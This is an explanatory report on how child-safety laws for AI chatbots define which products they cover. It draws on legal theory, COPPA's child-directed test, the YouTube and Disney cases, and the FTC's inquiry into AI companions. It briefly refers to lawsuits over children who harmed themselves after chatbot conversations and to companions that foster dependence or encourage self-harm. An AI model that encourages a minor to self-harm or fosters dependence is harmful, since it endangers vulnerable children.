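# Deciding which AI products child-safety law should cover

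## What a scope definition does and how it can fail

Child-safety laws for artificial intelligence (AI) place duties on companies whose chatbots talk with minors. A chatbot is software that replies to a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Some duties are light, such as regularly reminding users that they are talking to a machine, while others require companies to check ages or keep minors out. Many of these laws are American and recent. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, and by March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 more bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). The bills reflect complaints made in a series of lawsuits, most of them brought by parents whose children had harmed themselves, or tried to, after talking with chatbots.

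Every such law needs a scope definition, the part that sets out which products it covers. Drafting one is hard because very different products can hold much the same conversation. Companies sell companion apps as artificial friends, partners or characters to talk to. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are offered for any task, but a child can also confide in them. A tutoring program may use the same kind of language model (the program, trained on huge amounts of text, that composes the replies) to explain fractions. A definition broad enough to cover every companion app may also cover the tutoring program, and narrowing it to exclude the tutoring program may leave out general assistants. The statutes usually call the products they cover "companion chatbots", but the definition of that term differs from one statute to the next.

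### Three switches

A child-safety law for AI products can be divided into three parts. The scope definition determines which products the law covers. The second part determines whether any user triggers the company's duties or only a minor does. The third determines what the company then has to do.

The recent state laws apply to companies based on their products, and they hold the operator responsible. *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, by the attorney Eichen, explains that the operator is whoever makes the chatbot available to users, regardless of whose language model it runs on. A small firm that pays to use a large laboratory's model and presents it as a cartoon character is therefore responsible for that chatbot.

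States set the user switch differently even where the duty is the same. Many require a reminder every three hours during a conversation. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, Colorado and Iowa require it for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require it only for minors. Eichen classifies all four as having the same very broad product switch, which covers any publicly accessible service that primarily simulates human conversation. An adult using the same product could therefore see the reminder in Iowa but not in Idaho, solely because the user switches differ.

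The Future of Privacy Forum groups the duties in the 2026 bills into six categories: transparency, age assurance (any method of establishing or estimating a user's age) and access controls for minors, content safety, professional licensing, data protection, and liability. How much harm a law does by covering too many products depends heavily on which of these duties it imposes. A mathematics tutor would lose almost nothing by having to display a notice that it is software, but it would lose its pupils if it had to shut out minors.

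A law can make up for a broad scope definition by prohibiting only a few things. Suppose a law covers every chatbot on the market but only forbids them to encourage self-harm when talking with a minor. The AI tutor falls under this law but has nothing to change. This kind of law, called a feature prohibition, covers many products but bans only listed features, usually for minors.

Light duties soften the effect of covering too much, but a product outside the scope definition has no duties at all, however strict the rest of the law is. Narrowing the user switch also creates problems. If duties apply only when a company has actual knowledge, meaning it knows that a user is a child, the company has a reason not to find out. If the law requires age assurance instead, adults have to go through the check too, which brings back some of the breadth that narrowing removed.

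### Four kinds of scope definition

A function definition covers products based on what they do for their users. A hypothetical clause might read, "This Act covers any chatbot that provides its user with companionship." This could be applied as a purpose test, which covers chatbots designed or marketed for companionship, or as a capability test, which covers any chatbot able to provide it, whatever its maker intended. The choice matters most for general assistants, which can provide companionship but are not sold for that purpose.

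A feature definition lists design elements or behaviours, as in "This Act covers any chatbot that remembers earlier conversations and asks about the user's feelings without being prompted." An official can check a product against the list without deciding what the product is for. But the drafter has to guess correctly which features are associated with harm.

An audience test defines scope by a product's intended or actual users, for example, "This Act covers any chatbot that its operator directs to children, or that a significant number of children use." A product aimed at adults but popular with teenagers can meet the second condition without meeting the first.

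A risk definition is based directly on the danger: "This Act covers any chatbot likely to cause serious harm to children, having regard to the probability and the severity of the harm." This clause comes closest of the four to what the legislature wants, but it is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to estimate the probability.

Published guides to the laws use different terms from these and from one another. The Future of Privacy Forum divides companion-chatbot definitions into capability-based (California's), behaviour-based (New York's) and intent-based (a proposed federal bill, the GUARD Act). These correspond roughly to a capability test, a feature definition and a purpose test. Captain Compliance's *Chatbot State Laws*, a vendor's guide, classes California's law as "functional". The law firm Knobbe Martens, in its *State Spotlight*, describes the behaviours on New York's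 list as things a product is "capable of", which makes that law sound like a capability test too. In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck and Fryc (2026) separate chatbots, companion chatbots and mental health chatbots, then rank the definitions of each from broad to narrow.

"Risk-based" is the most ambiguous label. A law-firm article, *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, applies it to duties that vary with how a company uses its chatbot, which fall under the third switch. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Schuett (2019) applies it to scope definitions based on a system's technique, application or capabilities. By Schuett's usage, the companionship clause above is already risk-based.

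### Counting the errors

A scope definition can fail by over-inclusion, covering products that do not cause the harm the law targets, or by under-inclusion, missing products that do. Most real definitions fail in both ways to some degree, and it can be hard to say which of two definitions is better.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 chatbots, 50 harm children. Definition A covers 40 of the harmful chatbots and 200 harmless ones. It therefore misses 10 of the 50 harmful chatbots (20%), and 200 of the 240 it covers (83%) are harmless. Definition B covers 20 harmful chatbots and 10 harmless ones. It misses 30 of the harmful chatbots (60%), but a smaller share of the chatbots it covers are harmless (10 of 30, or 33%).

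Which law is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose missing one harmful product is as bad as burdening *w* harmless ones. A's errors then add up to 10*w* + 200 and B's to 30*w* + 10, and the two are equal when *w* is 9.5. Someone who thinks missing a harmful product is worse than needlessly regulating ten tutors should prefer A. The value of *w* depends on the duty the law imposes, since a ban hurts a harmless product far more than a disclosure rule does.

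The comparison so far counts products, not the children who use them. IAPP's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 64% of surveyed American teenagers use AI chatbots, with about three in ten reporting daily use. Children's use is not spread evenly across products. Suppose that one of the 50 harmful products is a general assistant with 5 million child users, that every other product on the market has 20,000, and that A contains an exemption (a clause that takes a product out of a definition it would otherwise meet) for general assistants, while B does not. The assistant is then among the 10 harmful products that A misses and among the 20 that B catches. Weighted by child users, A misses 87% of the harmful products and B misses 10%.

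Weighting by users can also mislead, because a product may harm very few of the children who use it. If the small harmful apps harm 1 in 100 of their child users and the assistant harms 1 in 10,000, then each small app harms 200 children, the assistant harms 500, and the ranking reverses again.

| What the miss rate counts | Definition A misses | Definition B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful products | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
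| Child users of harmful products | 5.18 million of 5.98 million (87%) | 0.6 million of 5.98 million (10%) |
| Children harmed | 2,300 of 10,300 (22%) | 6,000 of 10,300 (58%) |

With these numbers, the two definitions miss the same number of harmed children when the assistant harms about 1 in 1,200 of its child users. Definition A, which exempts general assistants, misses fewer harmed children than the other definition below that rate and more above it. Much of the disagreement over whether companion laws should cover general assistants is about how often those assistants harm children.

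The assistant can change the other measure too. Suppose it is instead one of the 10 harmless products that B covers, and all 50 harmful products are small. Then 93% of the children using products that B covers are using harmless ones, compared with 83% for A, so B no longer looks like the careful choice.

### Why no wording escapes both errors

The legal philosopher Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* why rules in general fit some cases badly. A rule rests on a justification, for instance that only responsible people should drive. Officials cannot assess responsibility at the roadside, so the rule substitutes a generalisation, such as that nobody under sixteen may drive. This excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and allows some careless forty-year-olds to drive. The generalisation is a rule, rather than a rule of thumb, if officials follow it even in those cases instead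 of going back to the justification each time. Having a rule therefore means accepting some misfit at the edges. Even a rule that fits perfectly when passed can misfit later, in circumstances its drafters could not have imagined.

Schauer adds that it is easier to make an exception to a rule than to extend the rule to a case it leaves out. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can easily admit a well-behaved guide dog, but using the same sign to turn away a bear stretches the rule and so asserts more authority. By the same reasoning, an official can more easily exempt a harmless AI tutor from a chatbot law than extend the law to a harmful product outside its text, which argues for drafting the law broadly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Schauer concedes that the asymmetry presupposes a view about whether mistakenly using official power is worse than mistakenly failing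 to use it, and because a small tutoring company has to comply or leave the market long before any official exempts it.

A legislature may also enact a standard instead of a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. The legislature decides the content of a rule before anyone acts ("no chatbot with memory may serve minors"), while a court decides afterwards what a standard required ("no chatbot may pose an unreasonable danger to minors"). A rule takes more work to make because the legislature has to investigate first, but a standard takes more work to use because each company, and then each court, has to work out the answer afresh. Rules are therefore worth the extra initial work when the same question comes up often.

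Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. A sufficiently detailed rule can fit as closely as a subtle standard, but critics who blame rules for over- and under-inclusion tend to compare a simple rule with a subtle standard. Detail may even be unavoidable, because people devise schemes to get around simple commands, as Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules*. This analysis largely assumes that the state can obtain the relevant facts at some cost, before or after the event. But chatbot companies know much more about their products than legislators do, and they can change a product between the vote and the first court case.

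*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article by the administrative lawyer Diver, comes closest to a drafter's manual. It builds loosely on an earlier economic model by Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner. Diver wants a rule to be transparent, so that its words mean the same to everyone; accessible, so that people can apply it without great effort; and congruent, so that its results match the policy behind it. Diver's example is the retirement of airline pilots. "No pilot over sixty" is transparent but grounds many safe pilots. "No pilot who poses an unreasonable risk" sounds congruent, but people will interpret it differently. Tables that combine age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort the pilots accurately, but they would be laborious to use.

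Diver then considers the obvious solutions, which chatbot laws also rely on. The first is to keep the simple rule and add exceptions for deserving cases. But then someone has to define which pilots deserve an exception, and the same problems return: "reasonably healthy" is vague, a weightlifting test is clear but irrelevant, and the tables are as laborious as before. Exemptions for tutoring products have the same problem. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that many bills exempt customer-service tools without specifying what happens when such a tool also chats about other things, or whether its primary purpose decides. A topic limit, which exempts a product only if it cannot respond outside a stated subject, is far clearer, but a good tutoring product would lose the exemption for answering a stray question about lunch.

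The second option is to keep the vague standard and add a list of factors. Diver finds that this adds little transparency if nobody says what each factor means or how much weight it carries. Making the text more precise often just replaces errors of misapplication, where people misread a vague text, with errors of misspecification, where the text itself draws the line in the wrong place. Politics also favours vagueness, because a large body of legislators can agree on "unreasonable" more easily than on a number.

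Diver advises adding up the costs of each version (non-compliance, misfit, rulemaking, enforcement) and choosing the one with the lowest total. Congruence should take priority where misclassification is very costly, and transparency where officials face a great many small cases. But Diver admits that hardly anyone can measure these costs, and warns that general conclusions about the right degree of precision are suspect.

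### Regulating conduct, or defining the thing better

*You Might Be a Robot* (Casey and Lemley, 2020) argues that robots and AI may have no right definition, because the technology is so varied and changes so fast. It says a California law on social-media bots defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone in their pocket might count as one. The paper first recommends regulating behaviour rather than a class of machine, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must distinguish robots from other things, it recommends that courts do so case by case, using functional criteria. If there must be a fixed definition, the paper recommends that it be short-lived and written by regulators rather than legislators.

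The first recommendation is appealing for child safety because a ban on encouraging a minor to self-harm would cover both companion apps and general assistants without burdening a tutoring app that doesn't do this. But some duties, such as building age checks or parental controls, apply before anything goes wrong, so a company needs to know in advance whether the law covers its product. Harmful conduct is also not always easier to define than a product category. If the harm lies in a dependence that grows over months, the law would have to forbid something like "fostering dependence", which a court will find no easier to define than "companion". Case-by-case identification has the further drawback that a child may have to be injured before there is a first case.

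Schuett would still put the definition in the statute. Some object that courts have always coped with imprecise language, but Schuett replies that giving them a vague term only changes who has to solve the problem. Schuett does not dispute Casey and Lemley's view that courts would solve it better than legislators, and treats the question as a matter of legal tradition. Schuett sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It must not be over-inclusive, must not be under-inclusive, and must be precise, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. These four requirements derive from general principles of European and American law, such as proportionality and the rule against vague statutes. The other two are good legislative practice: officials should be able to apply the definition easily, using information they typically have, and it should survive technical progress.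 The term "artificial intelligence" meets these requirements poorly because it is broad enough to include game-playing programs and depends on the disputed notion of intelligence.

Schuett proposes instead to start from the risk and define scope by its causes, which are a system's technique (how it works), application (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). By Schuett's own scoring, definitions by application avoid over-inclusion but miss some dangerous systems, while definitions by technique or capability are both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Schuett therefore suggests combining elements, as in a law that covers only facial recognition systems that police use and that rely on a particular kind of machine learning. This reduces over-inclusion, but each added condition can only shrink the set of products covered, so under-inclusion stays the same or gets worse.

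Schuett also rates capabilities as precise, reasoning that a machine either can move objects or cannot. Social capabilities are less clear-cut. California's definition depends partly on whether a system can meet "a user's social needs", and Knobbe Martens points out that the statute doesn't define those terms. Schuett's list works better as a set of questions to ask about a draft than as a pass-or-fail test.

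### Six test products

Diver suggests testing a rule by asking people to apply it to hypothetical cases. The share of answers that match the rulemaker's intention measures congruence, the agreement among respondents measures transparency, and the time they need measures accessibility. Diver calls these expensive proxies, but even without a panel of respondents, fixed cases make it much harder to accept a definition just because it sounds good in the abstract. The six invented products below are such cases. They all run on the same language model, supplied by another company, so they differ only in design, marketing and users.

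| Product | Memory | Persona | Topics | Marketing | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Keeps all past conversations | A friend or partner whom the user designs; asks about feelings unprompted | Any | As a friend who is always there, for adults only | 200,000, including 20,000 minors who gave a false age |
| General assistant | Keeps facts about the user between conversations, unless the user switches this off | A product name and no character, though it plays one on request; discusses feelings only if the user raises them | Any | As help with any task, for ages 13 and up | 50 million, including 5 million minors, most of whom gave their true age |
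| School tutor | Keeps a record of the pupil's mistakes and nothing else | None; never asks about feelings | Mathematics only; a filter blocks everything else | To schools | 20,000 pupils aged 10 to 14, on accounts that schools set up |
| Homework helper | Keeps all past conversations, personal matters included | A named older student; asks unprompted how the child's day went and how the child feels | School subjects and anything else the child brings up | To parents, as a study aid | 20,000 children aged 9 to 16, on accounts that parents set up |
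| Video game character | Keeps what the player said and did within one saved game | An innkeeper in a fantasy story; asks about feelings only as part of the plot | The game's world; it steers other talk back to the story, but a persistent player can get round this | As part of a game for ages 12 and up | 40,000 players, half of them minors; the company does not ask their age |
| Talking toy | Keeps the child's name, likes and past conversations | A plush bear that calls itself the child's friend; asks about feelings unprompted | Any, with a filter for sex and violence | To parents, as a playmate for ages 4 to 8 | 20,000 children aged 4 to 8, on accounts that parents set up |

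The tutor and the homework helper both teach, and a parent might group them together, but the homework helper has the memory and manner of a companion app. The companion app and the toy both offer friendship, though the app is officially for adults and the toy is for small children. The general assistant can do nearly everything the companion app does. The two differ mostly in how their makers sell them and in whether the user or the product brings up feelings first.

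## COPPA's test of services directed to children, from 1998

The United States has had an audience test for online services since 1998, when Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, wrote the rule that puts the Act into practice, and the rule took effect in April 2000. A company covered by the rule must tell parents what personal information it collects from children under 13 and get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Personal information includes names, photographs, recordings of a child's voice and persistent identifiers, which are numbers (in a cookie, for example) that let a company recognise a returning user. Companies can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

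COPPA is a privacy law. According to the FTC staff's FAQ, *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, it gives parents control over their children's data and does not aim to keep children away from particular kinds of content. A companion app could therefore get a parent's consent, comply fully with COPPA and still encourage a nine-year-old to talk to it all night. For someone drafting an AI law, COPPA is useful for its definition of scope, which companies and officials have been applying for more than 25 years.

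### Two routes into the law

The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulation, covers commercial operators of websites or online services "directed to children", meaning those that target children under 13. It also covers commercial operators of services for the general public if they have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child.

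If a service is directed to children, its operator must normally treat every visitor as a child. The operator of a general service has no duties under COPPA until it knows that a particular user is a child, and then it must either meet the notice and consent requirements or delete that child's information. Since 2013, COPPA's rules have also included an intermediate category, the mixed-audience service, which targets children but not as its main audience.

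| | Mainly for children | Mixed audience | General audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the operator must treat as a child | Every visitor | Visitors who say they are under 13, if the operator asks everyone's age first | Visitors the operator actually knows to be under 13 |
| May it ask ages to limit its duties? | Generally no | Yes | Yes, but it need not ask |
| May it shut out under-13s? | No | No | Yes |

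Unlike a general service, a service aimed partly at children may not turn children away (bottom row). It must either offer them something that works without collecting their data or ask their parents for consent.

### The factors

The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by looking at a list of factors, most of which an official could check by opening the product.

Subject matter is the first factor on the list. The staff guide treats dress-up games and playing with toys as signs of a children's service. Employment, personal finance, politics and home improvement suggest the opposite, unless the operator is deliberately targeting children. Visual content comes next, followed by animated characters. The rule groups these characters with "child-oriented activities and incentives", which would presumably include a sticker for finishing a level. FTC guidance for people who post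 videos on YouTube says that bright colours or animation do not automatically make a video child-directed, because some animation appeals to everyone.

The rule then lists music and other audio, the age of models (the people pictured), and the presence of child celebrities or celebrities who appeal to children. An older version of the FTC rule listed only "visual or audio content" and the age of models at this point, so the agency has lengthened the list as children's media changed. The FTC also considers the language and any "other characteristics" of the service, as well as the advertisements that promote it or appear on it. Commercials for dolls, for example, are evidence that an app's users include children.

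The FTC also considers reliable empirical evidence about who uses the service and evidence about whom the operator intended it for. A company cannot avoid the test by banning children in its terms of service. A service meant for teenagers can count as directed to children if it attracts a substantial number of under-13s. However, having some child users is not enough to make a service child-directed.

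No single factor decides whether a service is directed to children, and none has a fixed weight. The FTC considers "the totality of the circumstances", reasoning that a factor may matter a great deal for one service and hardly at all for another. Suppose a puzzle game has cartoon animals, its maker advertises it only to adults, and 15% of its players are under 13. One official might stress the animals and the players' ages, another the advertising, and neither would have misread the rule. Diver's complaint about unweighted lists of factors applies fully here. FTC staff will not say in advance whether a given service is covered, and suggest that operators who are unsure consult a lawyer or an industry programme that the agency has approved.

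A points system would be clearer but easier to evade. If cartoon animals scored three points, the puzzle company could replace them with coloured blocks and keep the same players.

### The changes of 2013

The FTC revised the rule in 2013 to deal with two kinds of service that fitted the original scheme badly.

A film studio's website about a cartoon may target seven-year-olds along with their parents and older siblings. Treating all of them as children would mean seeking parental consent for adults. The mixed-audience category allows the studio to ask each visitor's age and apply COPPA's protections only to those who say they are under 13. The question must be neutral, so visitors must be able to enter their real date of birth, the form may not default to an age of 13 or over, and the site should not suggest that younger visitors will miss out. A maths problem is no substitute for asking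 age because, according to the staff guide, many children under 13 can do complex maths and some older users can't.

To apply the mixed-audience category, an operator first asks whether its service is directed to children at all, and then whether children are the primary audience. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the notice announcing the most recent amendments, confirms that both steps use the same factors and the same weighing of all the circumstances. None of the listed factors distinguishes a secondary audience of children from a primary one. Mixed-audience status applies only to services that target children, so a general service that happens to have child users does not qualify.

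The other case the test fitted badly was the plug-in, another company's software that runs inside a website or app. A children's game might collect no data itself while an advertising network built into it tracks every player. In a 2012 proposal, the FTC reasoned that both companies should be responsible, the game's operator because it benefits from the tracking and the network because collecting such data is its business. The proposal covered networks that "know or have reason to know" they are dealing with a children's service. Under the final rule, a network is liable only if it actually knows that the game is directed to children. The game's operator is strictly liable, meaning that ignorance is no defence.

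The network gains that knowledge when the game's maker tells it, or when one of its staff recognises what kind of game it is. A list of children's sites from a parents' group would probably not be enough, according to the staff guide, and the network has no duty to investigate. So a two-person studio must find out what every plug-in in its game collects, while a large advertising company can wait until someone tells it. The FTC later proposed extending liability to companies that knowingly receive such data second-hand, but dropped the idea in 2025 because it could not see how a company with no direct relationship to the child or the parents would get consent.

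### The evidence added in 2025

The current amendments took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. They give four examples of evidence that the FTC may use when judging a service's actual or intended audience:

- marketing or promotional materials or plans
- what the operator has told consumers or third parties
- reviews by users or third parties
- the age of users on similar websites or services

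The FTC presented these as a clarification of what it already did. Most commenters on marketing plans and statements to third parties supported including them, partly because an operator controls what it says about its own product. This could matter a great deal for a companion app. If a company describes its app to the public as adults-only but tells investors that it is popular in primary schools, the statement to investors would count as evidence.

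Most of the opposition concerned the use of reviews and similar services as evidence. Companies objected that they cannot control what strangers write, that a competitor might plant false reviews, and that they have no access to the ages of another firm's users. The rule also does not define "similar". Some argued that the change would in effect impose a duty to investigate, when Congress had required actual knowledge. The FTC replied that weak evidence would receive little weight, that companies commonly track reviews and competitors anyway, and that it did not expect them to monitor everything. This reply addresses the burden of monitoring better than it addresses predictability, since an operator still cannot tell how much a bad review will count.

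The FTC had also asked whether to exempt an operator that studies its audience and finds that no more than a certain percentage is under 13. A large majority of those who commented on the idea opposed it. They feared that operators would manipulate the data or collect more personal information from everyone to measure ages, and pointed out that audiences change over time. The FTC rejected the exemption because a single number seemed inconsistent with a test of many factors, and because the studies would be harder for small companies to afford.

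Another abandoned proposal concerned something close to the difference between a tutor and a companion. Operators may use persistent identifiers without parental consent to keep a service running, and the FTC proposed barring them from using this exception to prompt a child to come back or stay longer. Supporters said such techniques exploit children's immaturity. Opponents pointed to useful prompts, such as homework reminders, notices of language lessons and messages telling a child it is their turn in a game. The FTC concluded that the wording was too broad because it would restrict helpful prompts along with harmful ones. It dropped the clause and said it might instead use its general power against unfair or deceptive practices in individual cases. In the previous section's terms, it rejected an over-inclusive rule about a feature and relied on a standard. Drafters of chatbot laws who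 want to list "encourages continued use" as a companion feature face the same problem with homework reminders.

### YouTube and the "made for kids" label

YouTube tested the boundary between the two routes. It was a general service that required account holders to be at least 13, but it also carried nursery rhymes and toy reviews that very young children watched in large numbers. On September 4, 2019, the FTC and New York's attorney general announced that YouTube and its owner, Google, would pay $170 million to settle charges that they had tracked children to show them personalised advertisements.

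The FTC treated each YouTube channel as a separate service, rather than arguing that YouTube as a whole was directed to children. It treated YouTube as a third party collecting data from the channels' viewers, so the FTC had to show actual knowledge. Inside Privacy, a law blog, quotes presentations in which the company described YouTube to toy brands as "The new 'Saturday Morning Cartoons'" and the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11. Meanwhile, YouTube was telling content providers that it had no users under 13. Dorsey & Whitney's *Google and YouTube to Pay $170 Million for COPPA Violations* (2019) adds that channel owners had told the company their videos were for young children, and that the company's staff had reviewed videos by hand to select some for the home screen of YouTube Kids, a separate app for children.

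This was unusually good evidence. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC would have had to prove in court that YouTube knew the nature of each channel. A case against a company that sold no advertising to toy makers and reviewed nothing by hand would have been much harder to prove, however many children used its service.

Under the settlement, YouTube had to build a system for channel owners to identify content directed to children. Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy* that some of YouTube's obligations went beyond what COPPA required. From January 2020, every owner had to say whether a channel or its individual videos were "made for kids", and YouTube ran software to catch mistakes. YouTube turned off personalised advertising, comments and various other features on videos marked "made for kids". These restrictions apply to everyone who watches the videos,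 including adults.

The label moved much of the work of applying the factors from YouTube to video creators. The FTC warned that creators who got it wrong could face penalties of up to $42,530 per video. Common Dreams (2019) reports that campaigners had advised against giving creators this work in a letter to the FTC two months before the settlement. They pointed out that creators had a reason not to comply, because Google warned them that turning off personalised advertisements might significantly reduce their revenue.

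The same letter cited a 2018 study, apparently by Reyes and colleagues, which found that 57% of apps in Google's Designed for Families programme violated COPPA, although Google required compliance. Hardly anyone could doubt that COPPA's scope definition covered apps that had joined this programme, but that clarity did not ensure compliance. The figure is now out of date because a ban on targeted advertising in children's apps followed in 2019.

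### What creators did next

The burden that a scope definition places on the products it covers is usually guessed. Economists could measure it here because the new policy affected one group of YouTube channels and not the rest. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,066 leading American channels from July 2018 to the end of 2020, covering 1.8 million videos. Before the settlement, 697 of these channels had made only children's videos, 597 had made both children's and other videos, and 3,772 had made no children's videos.

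The study uses a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change in channels without children's videos after January 2020 from the change in children's channels over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected all channels equally, such as a seasonal dip. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the settlement.

The final version of *COPPAcalypse?*, published in *Management Science*, reports that children's channels produced 18% less content than they otherwise would have, and that their views fell by 20%. Quality also declined, as the share of original content fell by 9%, captions written by hand fell by 28%, and viewers' ratings fell by 9%. Production and viewing became more concentrated in the largest children's channels.

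Johnson and colleagues attribute much of the fall in output to creators earning less. YouTube does not publish advertising prices, but one children's creator gave the researchers data showing a 73% fall. Many creators left the category. In 2020, 17.5% of the children's channels released nothing, compared with about 5% of the others. Among channels that had mixed children's videos with other material, 36% switched entirely to videos for older viewers. The researchers doubt that this was mostly relabelling, because only 10.9% of the channels that had made only children's videos became mixed, even though videos labelled for older viewers paid better.

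These numbers are an imprecise measure of COPPA's effect. YouTube removed personalised advertising and several kinds of personalised recommendation and notification at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects, and the researchers think YouTube may have removed more than the law required. Some advertisers may have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the effect, although output on those channels only continued its earlier upward trend. The sample biases the estimate in the other direction, because the researchers drew it from a 2021 list of top channels, which leaves out any channel that the settlement had ruined by then. The reduction in tracking of children may also justify the loss of videos.

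For chatbot laws, exits from the children's market and switches to other audiences matter more than the exact percentages. A law that applies only to products aimed at children gives companies a reason to stop making them. If a law imposes heavy duties on any chatbot aimed at minors, the maker of a good reading tutor may decide to sell to adult learners instead, while children keep using whatever general assistant is on the family computer.

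### Disney and the unit of classification

In September 2025 the Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, accused Disney of mislabelling its YouTube videos. According to the FTC, Disney set the audience for whole channels and did not check individual videos, so clips from children's films, including *Frozen*, *Toy Story* and *Coco*, went onto channels marked "not made for kids". The label allowed YouTube to collect data from the children watching and show them targeted advertisements. YouTube told Disney in mid-2020 that it had relabelled more than 300 of Disney's videos, but Disney continued to label by channel.

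Disney agreed to pay $10 million, and a federal judge approved the order in December 2025, according to the FTC. Disney stressed that the case concerned only its videos on YouTube, not its own platforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Disney agrees to pay $10 million for allegedly violating children’s privacy*.

*Frozen* is clearly for children under COPPA's factors. The dispute arose because Disney labeled videos by channel, although videos on the same channel differed in whether they were for children. COPPA allows for such differences to some degree, since a "portion" of a service can be directed to children when the whole is not. A general assistant has no obvious portions. It generates its replies during the conversation, so nobody can review and label them before a child sees them. On a platform that hosts thousands of user-made chatbot characters, each character might count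 as a portion, but then somebody would have to classify them all, and a character's name and picture may not indicate what it will talk about.

Under the order, Disney must run a programme to review its videos unless YouTube stops using the labels or adopts technology that can determine the age or age range of all its users. In guidance about the case, the FTC says it intends this provision to encourage such technology. Classifying users by age would avoid the problem of deciding what to label, but it would mean age checks for adults too.

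### The advantage of not knowing

The actual-knowledge test, by contrast, can give companies a reason not to ask users' ages. FTC guidance says that general services have no duty to investigate their users' ages, but that a company comes under COPPA if it collects information establishing that a visitor is under 13. For example, two hypothetical companies might have the same number of child users. One asks for dates of birth, identifies 10,000 children under 13, and must now meet the notice and consent requirements for each of them. The other never asks and has no duties under COPPA, unless the FTC can show that it learned of the children some other way or that its service is directed to children.

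The staff guide cites Path, Playdom, Sony BMG and Yelp as examples of what can happen when a company asks for users' ages and then neither blocks children under 13 nor gets their parents' consent. Under COPPA, a company can avoid this by asking for age neutrally and turning away everyone who gives an age below 13. It may then rely on the answers, even when children lie, until it learns that a particular user is under 13. But this leaves children either shut out of the service or on it under a false age, where they receive none of the protections meant for them.

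One of the industry programmes that the FTC has approved to oversee compliance supported the percentage exemption. According to the FTC's summary in the 2025 notice, the programme argued that operators would then study their audiences thoroughly without fear of producing evidence for the government to use against them. This suggests that such fear currently deters some operators from studying their audiences thoroughly.

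Chatbots make it harder to decide whether a company has actual knowledge that a user is a child. For online forums, the FTC staff guide says that a company may lack actual knowledge if a child posts their age and nobody in the organisation is aware of the post. It may have that knowledge if it monitors posts or a responsible employee sees one. Children also tell chatbots their age or school year, and the company's software processes every such message and may respond to that information, although no employee reads it. The forum guidance does not settle whether the company then has actual knowledge. A company that builds a tool to spot young users will find it harder to claim that it lacks this knowledge.

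A photograph of a child is personal information under COPPA, so collecting visitors' pictures to estimate their ages can trigger the law. In the 2025 rulemaking, a company asked for an exception for pictures collected for this purpose. The FTC had not proposed such an exception and did not add one. It noted that information from another source, such as a reliable third-party platform, would not count as information collected from the child.

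### Talking toys and AI companions

COPPA already covers some AI products for small children. The staff guide lists connected toys, smart speakers and voice assistants among the online services covered, and gives the example of a toy that answers a child's spoken question by searching the internet. The FTC does not require parental consent for a voice recording if the toy uses it only in place of typed words and deletes it straight after answering. The 2025 amendments wrote a similar exception into the rule. A toy that remembers a child's name and past conversations, like the talking bear in the previous section, would need a parent's consent. The factors work well here because a plush bear marketed for ages 4 to 8 is clearly directed to children.

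The FTC's interest in AI companions goes well beyond toys. On September 10, 2025, it used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order seven companies to report on their chatbots. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the title of the underlying resolution refers to companies that offer "Generative AI Companion Products or Services". The companies had 45 days to respond, so the first answers were due in late October.

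The FTC's inquiry covers more companies than its title suggests. According to Fortune (2025), the orders went to Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk with invented characters, but also to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, xAI and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The agency said it wanted to know what steps the companies had taken to evaluate the safety of their chatbots "when acting as companions", and to limit their use by children and teenagers. A chatbot can act as a companion in some conversations and not in others, so ChatGPT could be a companion one day and help with a spreadsheet the next. The inquiry can still proceed because the FTC picked the companies by name. But a statute that applied to a chatbot only "when acting as a companion" would leave most makers of general assistants partly covered all the time.

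The inquiry also covers teenagers, whom COPPA leaves out. Congress limited COPPA to children under 13 because it considered them particularly vulnerable to marketers and less able to understand what happens to their data. There is no reason for a chatbot law concerned with emotional dependence or self-harm to use the same age limit.

Raising the age in COPPA's test would not solve the problem, because most of its factors are signs of content made for young children. A general assistant is typically an empty text box with no cartoons, songs, human models or child celebrities, and its subject matter is whatever the user brings up. A companion app may have plenty of pictures, but the same character can appeal to a lonely sixteen-year-old and a lonely thirty-year-old. Evidence about actual users and marketing plans would still be informative, if somebody had collected it. States that copied COPPA's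 factors into laws protecting older minors have had to defend those laws in court. The United Kingdom chose a test based on whether children are likely to use a service, even if it is not aimed at them.

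## The UK's "likely to be accessed by children" test, from 2020

The United Kingdom adopted a wider audience test in the Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code. The Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, to write the code. It took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. The code covers online services "likely to be accessed by children" in the UK and counts everyone under 18 as a child. Unlike COPPA, it can apply to a company that neither targets children nor knows it has child users. California copied the test in 2022 and has had to defend its version in court.

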